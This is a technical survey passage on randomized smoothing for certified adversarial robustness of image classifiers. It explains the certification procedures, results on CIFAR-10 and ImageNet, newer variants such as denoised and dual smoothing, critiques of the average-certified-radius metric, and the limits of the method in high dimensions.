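A perturbation δ can lower Φ⁻¹ of the top class's probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The gap therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so it stays positive while ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The Lipschitz form is more general because it holds for the average, over Gaussian noise, of any function with values between 0 and 1. It therefore covers a network's averaged class scores as well as vote shares.

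### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, because that would require the network's answer at every point in the cloud. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to classify an input and another, which needs far more samples, to certify it. In both, the user sets an error probability α, usually 0.001.

PREDICT returns a label without a radius:

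1. Run n noisy copies of x through f and count the answers.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split this uneven between them. If the probability of a split at least as uneven is α or less, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. If 100 votes are split between two classes and α = 0.001, it returns the leading class only if that class has at least 67 votes.

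CERTIFY returns a label and a radius:

1. Run a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

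Fresh copies are needed because a class can win the first count partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overstate its share. CERTIFY assigns all the remaining probability to one rival class instead of estimating the runner-up's share. This makes the radius smaller when several classes share the remainder. With pA = 0.6 and a true runner-up share of 0.2, the radius is 0.25σ, while the full formula would allow 0.55σ. Cohen and colleagues found that one rival usually gets nearly all of the remainder, so the shortcut typically reduces the radius only slightly.

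### A worked certificate

Suppose a developer certifies a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and the candidate class gets 99,000 votes. The observed share is 0.99, but the true pA could be slightly lower. CERTIFY uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of pA at which 99,000 or more votes would occur with a probability of only 0.001. Here it is about 0.989. The radius is then

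R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15

No change with an ℓ2 length below this radius can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The answer would stay the same if an attacker changed one value in the image by its full range, or every value by about five brightness levels.

The error probability of 0.001 is the maximum chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the bound on pA too high, which could make the radius too large. When the bound is correct, the guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, however the attacker finds it.

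### The ceiling on the radius

Even a unanimous vote yields a limited radius, because n samples cannot show that pA is exactly 1. If the true probability is p, the chance that all n votes agree is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), so the largest radius CERTIFY can return is

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

With α = 0.001, the ceiling rises very slowly with the number of samples:

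| Samples n | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With the usual 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is about 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1. Ten times as many samples would raise it by only 14%, so in practice certifying larger radii requires more noise.

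### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each noise level and certified 500 test images. The table gives certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius, and the radius 0 column is the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
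| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The zeros occur because those radii exceed the ceiling for the noise level. With σ = 0.25, nearly half the images had a certified radius of at least 0.5, but none could reach 1.0 however consistent the votes were. A summary table in the same paper attributes the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, which must be a mistake because the ceiling for that noise level is 1.91.

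More noise allows certificates at larger radii but lowers accuracy at small radii. The model with σ = 1 has certificates out to radius 3, but it misclassifies or abstains on more than half of the unaltered images.

In 2019, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images, so a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 was a large advance. Better-trained base classifiers have since raised these figures.

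On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues used a 110-layer network and certified the full test set:

| Noise level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

These figures are approximate because each certificate has a probability of up to 0.001 of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that gives a true lower bound on certified accuracy. With 500 images and 99.9% confidence, it lowers the ImageNet figure from 49% to about 48%.

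They also compared smoothing with a 2018 method by Wong and colleagues, which trains a network together with a proof of its robustness. A small smoothed network beat Wong and colleagues' network of the same design at all but the smallest radii, and the 110-layer smoothed network beat it at every radius. However, Wong and colleagues' certificates hold with certainty, while those from smoothing hold only with high probability.

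Doubling a picture's width and height lets a classifier tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the radius, because it can average each 2 × 2 block of pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise. The larger picture has four times as many values, though, so the change allowed per value stays the same if the attacker spreads it evenly.

### Time and abstentions

On a graphics card from 2018, certifying one image with 100,000 samples took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, the 500 ImageNet images would take about 15 hours on one card, and the full set of 50,000 about two months.

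PREDICT is much cheaper. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues measured its performance on ImageNet:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 4. Most of the extra abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong anyway, so using only 100 loses little accuracy.

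An attacker can make abstentions far more common. The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier g, which always returns the leading class, however small its lead, but PREDICT returns a class only when the lead is clear. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave the correct class with just over half of the votes, and PREDICT will then usually abstain.

In the worked example above, a perturbation of length 1.10 is inside the certified radius of 1.15, but it could reduce the correct class's share to about 54%. At that share, PREDICT would almost always abstain with 100 copies but would normally return an answer with 10,000. At length 1.14, the share could fall to 50.4%, and PREDICT would usually abstain even with 10,000 copies.

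Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the correct class keeps a clear lead. Requiring at least 80% of the votes reduces the radius in the example to 0.5 × (2.29 − 0.84), or about 0.72. With that share, PREDICT would return the correct answer more than 99% of the time from 100 copies. A system that must always answer should therefore use the smaller radius, while one that can pass uncertain inputs to a person may accept the larger one.

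### Attacks beyond the radius

To test how much the certificates understate robustness, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They took images that it classified correctly with a certified radius R and searched for adversarial examples beyond R. They used a 20-step version of PGD that averaged gradients over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. The attack succeeded on 17% of the images within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R, so for about half of the images the true safe distance is less than twice the certified one.

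The other images may be more robust than their certificates show, or the attack may have been too weak. The attack maximised the average loss over noisy copies, which a few extremely wrong predictions can raise. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that it didn't directly aim to change the winner of the vote, which is the attacker's real goal.

Suppose there are two classes and an attacker can choose between two perturbations. One lowers the correct class's probability to 0.4 on every noisy copy, so the correct class loses every vote. The other leaves the probability at 0.9 on half of the copies and cuts it to 0.001 on the rest, so the correct class still ties. The average loss is 0.92 for the first perturbation and 3.51 for the second, so an attack that maximizes average loss selects the second, although only the first changes the answer.

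Salman and colleagues proposed computing the loss from the averaged probabilities. In the example, the averages are 0.40 and 0.45, so an attacker using this loss picks the perturbation that works. The 17% and 53% are therefore minimum figures, and a better attack could find adversarial examples for more of these images at the same distances.

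## Raising certified accuracy and lowering its cost

Training on clean photographs doesn't prepare a network for the noise that smoothing adds. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the range of pixel values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network smoothed at this noise level classified only 8.4% of unaltered test images correctly, below the 10% expected from random guessing. A network of the same design trained on noisy images reached 63.4%. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

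### Training on noisy images

The simplest remedy, which Cohen and colleagues used, is to add fresh Gaussian noise to the training images at the certification noise level and minimise the usual loss:

min over θ of E [ (1/m) Σᵢ L(θ, x + zᵢ, y) ], with each zᵢ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here m is the number of noisy copies of each image. With m = 1, training takes about as much computation as usual because it involves no attack. Training on noisy copies raises pA directly. However, random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so the network trains little on the images where the vote is easiest to overturn.

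### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

Salman and colleagues addressed this with SmoothAdv, which runs adversarial training against the smoothed classifier. Let F_y(x) be the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. The attack looks for the image within an ℓ2 distance ε that most lowers the average of this probability over the noise:

x̂ = argmax over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε of −log E[ F_y(x′ + z) ]

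Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attack estimates the gradient from m noisy copies:

∇ₓ′ ( −log( (1/m) Σᵢ F_y(x′ + zᵢ) ) )

The logarithm is outside the average. Putting it inside would give the weaker attack of Cohen and colleagues, which maximised the average loss.

One round of training runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise samples for each image in the batch.
2. Move the image through T attack steps, using the same noise samples to estimate the gradient at every step.
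3. Add those noise samples to the attacked image and train the network on the m results.

With ten steps and eight noisy copies, the attack takes 80 gradient computations per image, and the weight update takes eight more. Salman and colleagues used one to eight copies in training and up to 128 in testing, beyond which the attack hardly improved. The estimate is slightly biased, because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true average. An unbiased alternative that needs no gradients from the network produced a much weaker attack, probably because its estimates vary too much.

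SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 22% to 38% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, and from 7% to 18% at 2.0. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 9% to 17% at a radius of 3.5. Pre-training and extra unlabelled images improved the CIFAR-10 results further at small radii but made almost no difference at radii of 1.0 and above. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it trains the network on attacked images without the noise that smoothing adds.

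The proof still comes from running CERTIFY on the finished network, so a weak attack during training can lower the certified radii but cannot invalidate them.

### Removing the noise first

Retraining a large classifier for each noise level takes a lot of compute. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids the retraining by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier. The two together are still a function from images to labels, so the proof of the certificate applies to them unchanged.

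Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser, so neither part needed new training. A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise u in a mixture √a · x + √(1 − a) · u, where a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. Smoothing produces x + σu instead. Multiplying this by √a gives the expected mixture if

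σ = √( (1 − a)/a )

For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, a is 0.8. The model then estimates the noise once, and subtracting the estimate gives a clean-looking image for the classifier. Running the model's usual series of steps instead would be slow and let errors build up.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested this method on ImageNet with a 552-million-weight diffusion model and a 305-million-weight classifier:

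| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

At radius 0.5, this certified accuracy is 15 points above that of Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50, though the classifier is also far larger. The method needs less training, but certification takes more computation because every noisy copy has to pass through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

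The denoised images are also not quite natural ones. If û is the model's estimate of the noise u, the classifier receives

x + σ(u − û)

so any error in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by the noise level. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured the result on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. As σ increased, the denoised images moved further from the originals, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of perceived similarity.

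Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, which the 2022 method also allows, recovers much of the lost accuracy. Hedayatnia and colleagues went further by drawing random noise, changing it by one gradient-sign step (as in FGSM) to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tuning on the resulting image. This is again a min-max objective, but the inner search changes the noise rather than the photograph. Certification still uses ordinary random noise.

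On CIFAR-10, with the same small classifier throughout, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 23.0% without fine-tuning, 42.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 46.6% with the harder noise. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, the figures were 40%, 49% and 56%. The ImageNet test used only 100 images, so the seven-point gap between the last two figures represents only seven images.

### Letting the noise level vary

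Some images keep their label under heavy noise while others become unrecognisable, so using a single σ for all of them makes some certified radii smaller than they could be. But choosing σ separately for each image normally invalidates the certificate, because the proof assumes that the noise around x and the noise around x + δ have the same σ. If a small change to the image also changes the chosen σ, the votes at x no longer limit the votes at x + δ.

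Two earlier methods avoided this by storing regions of the input space during use and giving each region a fixed σ, but the treatment of one image then depended on which images had come before it. Other work showed that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma allow σ to vary only very slightly.

Sun and colleagues proved that σ needs to be constant only near the image being certified. If it does not change within a distance R_σ of x, and the usual certificate at that noise level gives a radius R_c, the answer is constant within

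R = min(R_σ, R_c)

The proof uses the Lipschitz form of the certificate. Every point inside the smaller ball has the same σ, so the usual limit on how fast the vote changes applies there, regardless of the values of σ outside the ball. Sun and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

A short list of noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, turns the choice of σ into a classification problem, which smoothing can certify too. Dual Randomized Smoothing therefore uses two smoothed networks:

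1. The first chooses σ from the list. CERTIFY gives the radius R_σ within which that choice cannot change.
2. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ. CERTIFY gives the radius R_c.
3. The system returns the label and the smaller radius.

Each certificate may fail with probability α/2, so the chance that either fails is at most α. This stricter setting shortens the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example.

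To train the first network, Sun and colleagues estimated each training image's radius at every noise level from 100 noisy copies. They turned the radii into soft labels proportional to exp(radius). An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets labels of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, so the loss is much higher if the network picks the wrong level. An image with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets labels of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, so the loss hardly depends on which level the network picks. They then fine-tuned the classifier at the chosen noise levels.

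The main comparison is with Multiscale, a 2024 method that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that certifies the image. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at each radius was:

| System | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
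| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Dual | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% | 3.1% |

Dual smoothing has higher certified accuracy than Multiscale at every radius here except zero. At radius 0.25, it reaches 57.5%, compared with 54.8% for Multiscale, and at 1.0 its accuracy is 15.7% higher in relative terms. On ImageNet, it gains 4.8 points at radius 0.5, 7.0 at 1.0 and 2.8 at 1.5, but loses 8.2 at 2.0.

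On CIFAR-10, at least one fixed noise level does better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.25, even though Sun and colleagues did not fine-tune the classifier for the fixed-noise results. On ImageNet, fixed σ = 0.5 is ahead at every radius up to 1.5, and fixed σ = 1.0 is ahead at 2.0. Dual smoothing has the benefit of covering the whole range of radii with one system, but a developer who knows which radius matters should still choose a single noise level for it.

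A shorter list of noise levels may be the better compromise. With only σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 available, and no fine-tuning, dual smoothing had 78.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost five points more than fixed σ = 0.5. Its certified accuracy was 1.0 point lower at radius 0.5 and 2.6 points lower at radius 0.75.

Certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.58 seconds, compared with 14.07 seconds for standard smoothing. Training on large datasets takes more computation. Labelling the ImageNet images with their best noise levels took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

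### Faster certificates and weaker guarantees

Most of the compute used in certification goes to running the network on tens of thousands of noisy copies of the input. Two methods from 2026 avoid most of these runs, but both lose part of the original guarantee.

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, from Lin and colleagues, replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It treats the network as linear around the image, so the class scores under noise follow a bell-shaped distribution with a known mean and spread. The calculation also allows for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. The method then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Drawing 100,000 such lists takes little compute because it doesn't require running the network. The share of lists in which the top class has the highest probability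 replaces pA in the radius formula.

Lin and colleagues' result is an estimate, although they describe it as a formal certificate. Their confidence bound covers the random error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the error from treating the network as linear or from replacing the true distribution with a Dirichlet one. A theorem in the paper limits the error from the Dirichlet replacement when the spread of the scores is small, but the radius doesn't account for that error. The linear approximation is also doubtful, because it holds for small changes and smoothing noise is not small.

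The error can be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports 81.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while CERTIFY gives 0.8%. CERTIFY estimates pA closely from 100,000 votes, so the 81.1% figure cannot be correct for the smoothed classifier. No proof shows that the figure holds for the original network either, and small attacks routinely fool undefended networks of this kind.

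*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), an earlier shortcut, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It trained a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, and the predicted radius was too large for 19% to 23% of CIFAR-10 test images, by 27% to 37% on average.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, take a more careful approach with proxy certificates, which keep a proof but change what it covers. The system adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the predicted label if its score exceeds a threshold. The proof guarantees that, on average, the system will approve at most 5% of future images after an attack within radius r has changed the prediction.

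Developers set the threshold with 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will meet. They run the full certificate on each of them. Only the images that fail it could lead to a false approval, so the threshold has to be high enough that the system rarely approves those. An attack can also raise the chance of approval, so the rate allowed during this calibration is lower than the target of α = 5%:

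allowed rate = Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ )

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. The calibration rule always counts one extra error as a precaution. With 500 images, that one error is 0.2%, which is more than 0.08%, so no useful threshold exists at radius 0.75.

The proxy therefore works best at small radii. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its certified accuracy was 48.5% at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing. At radius 0.5, it was 28.0%, compared with 47.6%. A heavier calibration, which uses up to 20,000 noisy copies per image but runs only once, reduces this gap and makes radius 0.75 usable.

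The 5% limit on false approvals is an average over all images, including those the proxy does not approve. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the rate may exceed 5% for particular classes or kinds of image, and the guarantee lapses if the images in use differ from those in the calibration set. An attacker who can choose which photographs to submit could concentrate on the kinds with higher rates. At radius 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of images, so the guarantee alone would allow about one approval in six to be false. The measured false-approval rate was much lower, at 0.26% of all images.

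| Method | What it guarantees | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | For each image, a proved radius, with error probability 0.001 | 9.8 seconds on CIFAR-10, 123.5 on ImageNet |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | Nothing proved; an estimated radius for each image | 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, 10.8 on ImageNet |
| Proxy certificate | Proved on average: at most 5% false approvals | 51 network runs, 50 of them to choose the label |
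| Proxy, then the full certificate if the proxy rejects | The same average guarantee | 829 network runs at radius 0.14 |
| Single-run proxy | An average guarantee for a label that itself depends on one random draw | 1 network run |

The full certificate in the proxy experiments took 2,000 runs. The times for the first two methods were measured on the same server hardware. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing cut the time for a small network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

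Developers who need certainty about each image from a single run have to use a different kind of network. LipNeXt, a 2026 design with up to two billion weights, limits how fast its outputs can change as its input changes. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 41.2% at radius 0.14, lower than with either the proxy or full smoothing.

### The trouble with average certified radius

Researchers often rank smoothing methods by average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should stop using ACR.

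Their first argument concerns a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. Its votes are always unanimous, so its certified radius grows without limit as the number of samples increases. It is right half the time on a balanced two-class dataset, so its ACR also grows without limit. Sun and colleagues compared it with a useful classifier that gets 90% of noisy copies right on every image. With σ = 1, the constant classifier has a higher ACR at 50 samples (0.565 to 0.544) and a slightly lower one at 100 (0.750 to 0.756). Its ACR is higher again at 200 samples (0.913 to 0.909) and stays higher for any larger number.

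The second argument applies to realistic classifiers. The radius rises steeply as pA approaches 1. With σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. That adds as much to the average as raising pA from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the image is still misclassified. A developer who wants a high ACR should therefore concentrate on raising pA for easy images and ignore the hard ones.

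Training methods appear to have moved in that direction. On CIFAR-10, methods with a higher ACR than plain noise training classified fewer images correctly at radius zero. Sun and colleagues compared how strongly easy and hard images influence the network's weights. The ratio of easy images' influence to hard images' influence was 0.45 for noise training, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the methods compared. They then set a new ACR record on CIFAR-10 by changing noise training to discard hard images, show easy ones more often and choose difficult noise for the easy ones.

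The newer methods do certify more images at large radii, but ACR alone cannot show which of two methods is better. Of ten papers that customised their networks and claimed a new record, seven relied on ACR without an improvement at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the full distribution of pA over the test images. For a given σ, that distribution determines certified accuracy at any radius, apart from sampling error.

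### Certified accuracy by radius

The table below gives certified accuracy at fixed ℓ2 radii, which avoids the problems of ACR. It omits the Laplace-bridged and proxy methods because neither proves a radius for each image. The rows for noise training, SmoothAdv and diffusion denoising use the best network at each radius, while dual smoothing uses one system at every radius. On ImageNet, noise training and SmoothAdv used a ResNet-50, while the later methods used larger classifiers and a large diffusion model, so part of the improvement comes from size. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 SmoothAdv with extra data still has the highest figure at radius 0.25, and the 2025 repair to diffusion denoising leads only at 0.75.

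| Method | Date | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.75 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 2019 (history) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 49% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv | 2019 (history) | 73% | 58% | 48% | 56% | 28% |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training and unlabelled images | 2019 (history) | 81% | 63% | 52% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoising, classifier unchanged | 2022 (history) | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 62% | 30% |
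| Diffusion denoising, classifier fine-tuned | 2022 (history) | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 68% | 39% |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned on difficult noise | 2025 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 74% | 40% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 2025 | 57.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 60.6% | 17.0% |

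## Reading a certificate: what it covers and what it leaves out

The best ImageNet figure in the table above is 74% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. That radius is smaller than it may seem. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over all of them can move each by only about 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

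### Converting between norms

If an attacker changes each of d values by e, the ℓ2 length of the change is e√d. No other change within an ℓ∞ budget of e is longer. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore protects against every ℓ∞ change smaller than

e = R/√d

| Image | Values | ℓ∞ change that an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers | ℓ2 radius needed for ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 radius needed for ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
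| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

The ImageNet certificate still covers many real changes. With a radius of 0.5, an attacker cannot change the classifier's answer by shifting about 16,000 of the image's values by one brightness level each.

An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius CERTIFY can return is 3.81σ, which requires a unanimous vote, so σ would have to be at least 1.6. At σ = 1, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network already failed on more than half of the unaltered images.

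On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. SmoothAdv certified 18% of images at radius 2.0, so it certifies at least 18% against those changes. The best adversarially trained network has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. The two figures are for different networks and measure different things, but requiring a proof from smoothing at this budget means accepting a much lower figure.

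Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 one loses just as much. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because an attacker with a larger ℓ2 budget could exceed 8/255 by putting the whole change into one value.

### Why different noise does not solve the problem

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm, but other noise can work better for the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) drew each noise value uniformly from a fixed interval and certified 42% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, compared with 26% for the earlier Laplace noise. For ℓ∞, three papers from 2020 found strong limits on what any noise can do.

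Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, gave the simplest proof. Suppose the base classifier sums all d values of the image and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value mostly cancels, so it moves the total by about σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by e moves the total by ed, which outweighs the noise once e exceeds roughly σ/√d. Tiny aligned changes fooled the 100-input classifier at the start by the same arithmetic.

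A real network may be nothing like this classifier. But a certificate that uses only the class probabilities pA and pB has to hold for every classifier with those probabilities, including this one. For any independent noise with a symmetric, continuous distribution, and pA of at least one half, the certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore at most

σ / (2√(2d)) · ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB )

With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this limit is about 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 2.3σ/√d, so changing the shape of the noise can increase the certified radius by at most a factor of about three. For an ImageNet picture and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.3/255, which is below 4/255. Uniform noise works well for ℓ1 but does far worse for ℓ∞, where its radius is always below 3.5σ/d and so shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, rather than 1/√d.

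More noise would raise these limits, but it also obscures the image. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that the variance of nearly every noise value must grow in proportion to d to keep the ℓ∞ radius the same. Their result also covers noise values that are not independent. For smoothing to protect every possible base classifier, the noise distributions around the original and attacked images must overlap so much that no classifier can reliably tell them apart. An ℓ∞ budget of e lets the attacker move a distance of e√d in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise must spread widely in all of them.

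The size of the required noise is less certain than its growth with image size. For an ImageNet picture with a budget of 4/255 and a gap of 0.5 between the top two class probabilities, Blum and colleagues' formula requires a typical noise value of at least 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Smoothed networks can tolerate noise of 0.3. Kumar and colleagues' limit requires at least 4.3 for independent noise, and Gaussian noise needs about 9. Some correlated noise could therefore do much better than Gaussian noise on pictures of this size without contradicting either theorem.

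Yang and colleagues let the noise vary arbitrarily from image to image, requiring only that some base classifier could still tell two distant images apart after smoothing. Even then, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If a certificate uses only class probabilities, dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d, as Salman and colleagues did, is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

None of this shrinks the ℓ2 radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes Wu and colleagues' limit on that radius, which has a factor of 5/√d, and describes it as falling with the dimension d. The limit's other factor is the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so the √d terms cancel and the limit is roughly 5σ for images of any size.

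Larger images can tolerate more noise, which should offset the factor of √d, but this has not happened in practice. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ℓ2 radii are about the same on small and large images.

### Certificates that use more information

One response is to smooth in fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first projects the image onto a lower-dimensional space. This removes directions that an attacker could exploit but along which natural images hardly vary.

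Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, attribute these limits to the certificates rather than to smoothing itself. Suppose the noise is uniform inside a ball and the network returns the correct class everywhere, so no attack can succeed. An attack moves the ball, and in high dimensions almost all of the moved ball lies outside the original one. The certificate uses only votes from the original ball and counts every point outside it as misclassified, so its lower bound on the correct class's share of the votes drops almost to zero.

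Ettedgui and colleagues also tested how often this matters for CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the correct class's share of the votes rose when they enlarged the ball slightly. They had proved that the usual certificate understates robustness wherever this happens. Probing the network with many kinds of noise could bring the certificate as close to the true robustness as desired without changing the classifier's answers, but in general the number of kinds needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

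Double sampling, from Li, Zhang and colleagues, adds just one measurement. It measures how often the network is right under the smoothing noise and again under a second distribution, which may contain only the shorter noise vectors. It then finds the worst-case classifier that matches both measurements. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary, so it gets some short noise vectors wrong as well as long ones. If the real network makes no mistakes on the short vectors, it cannot be that classifier, and the certificate can be larger.

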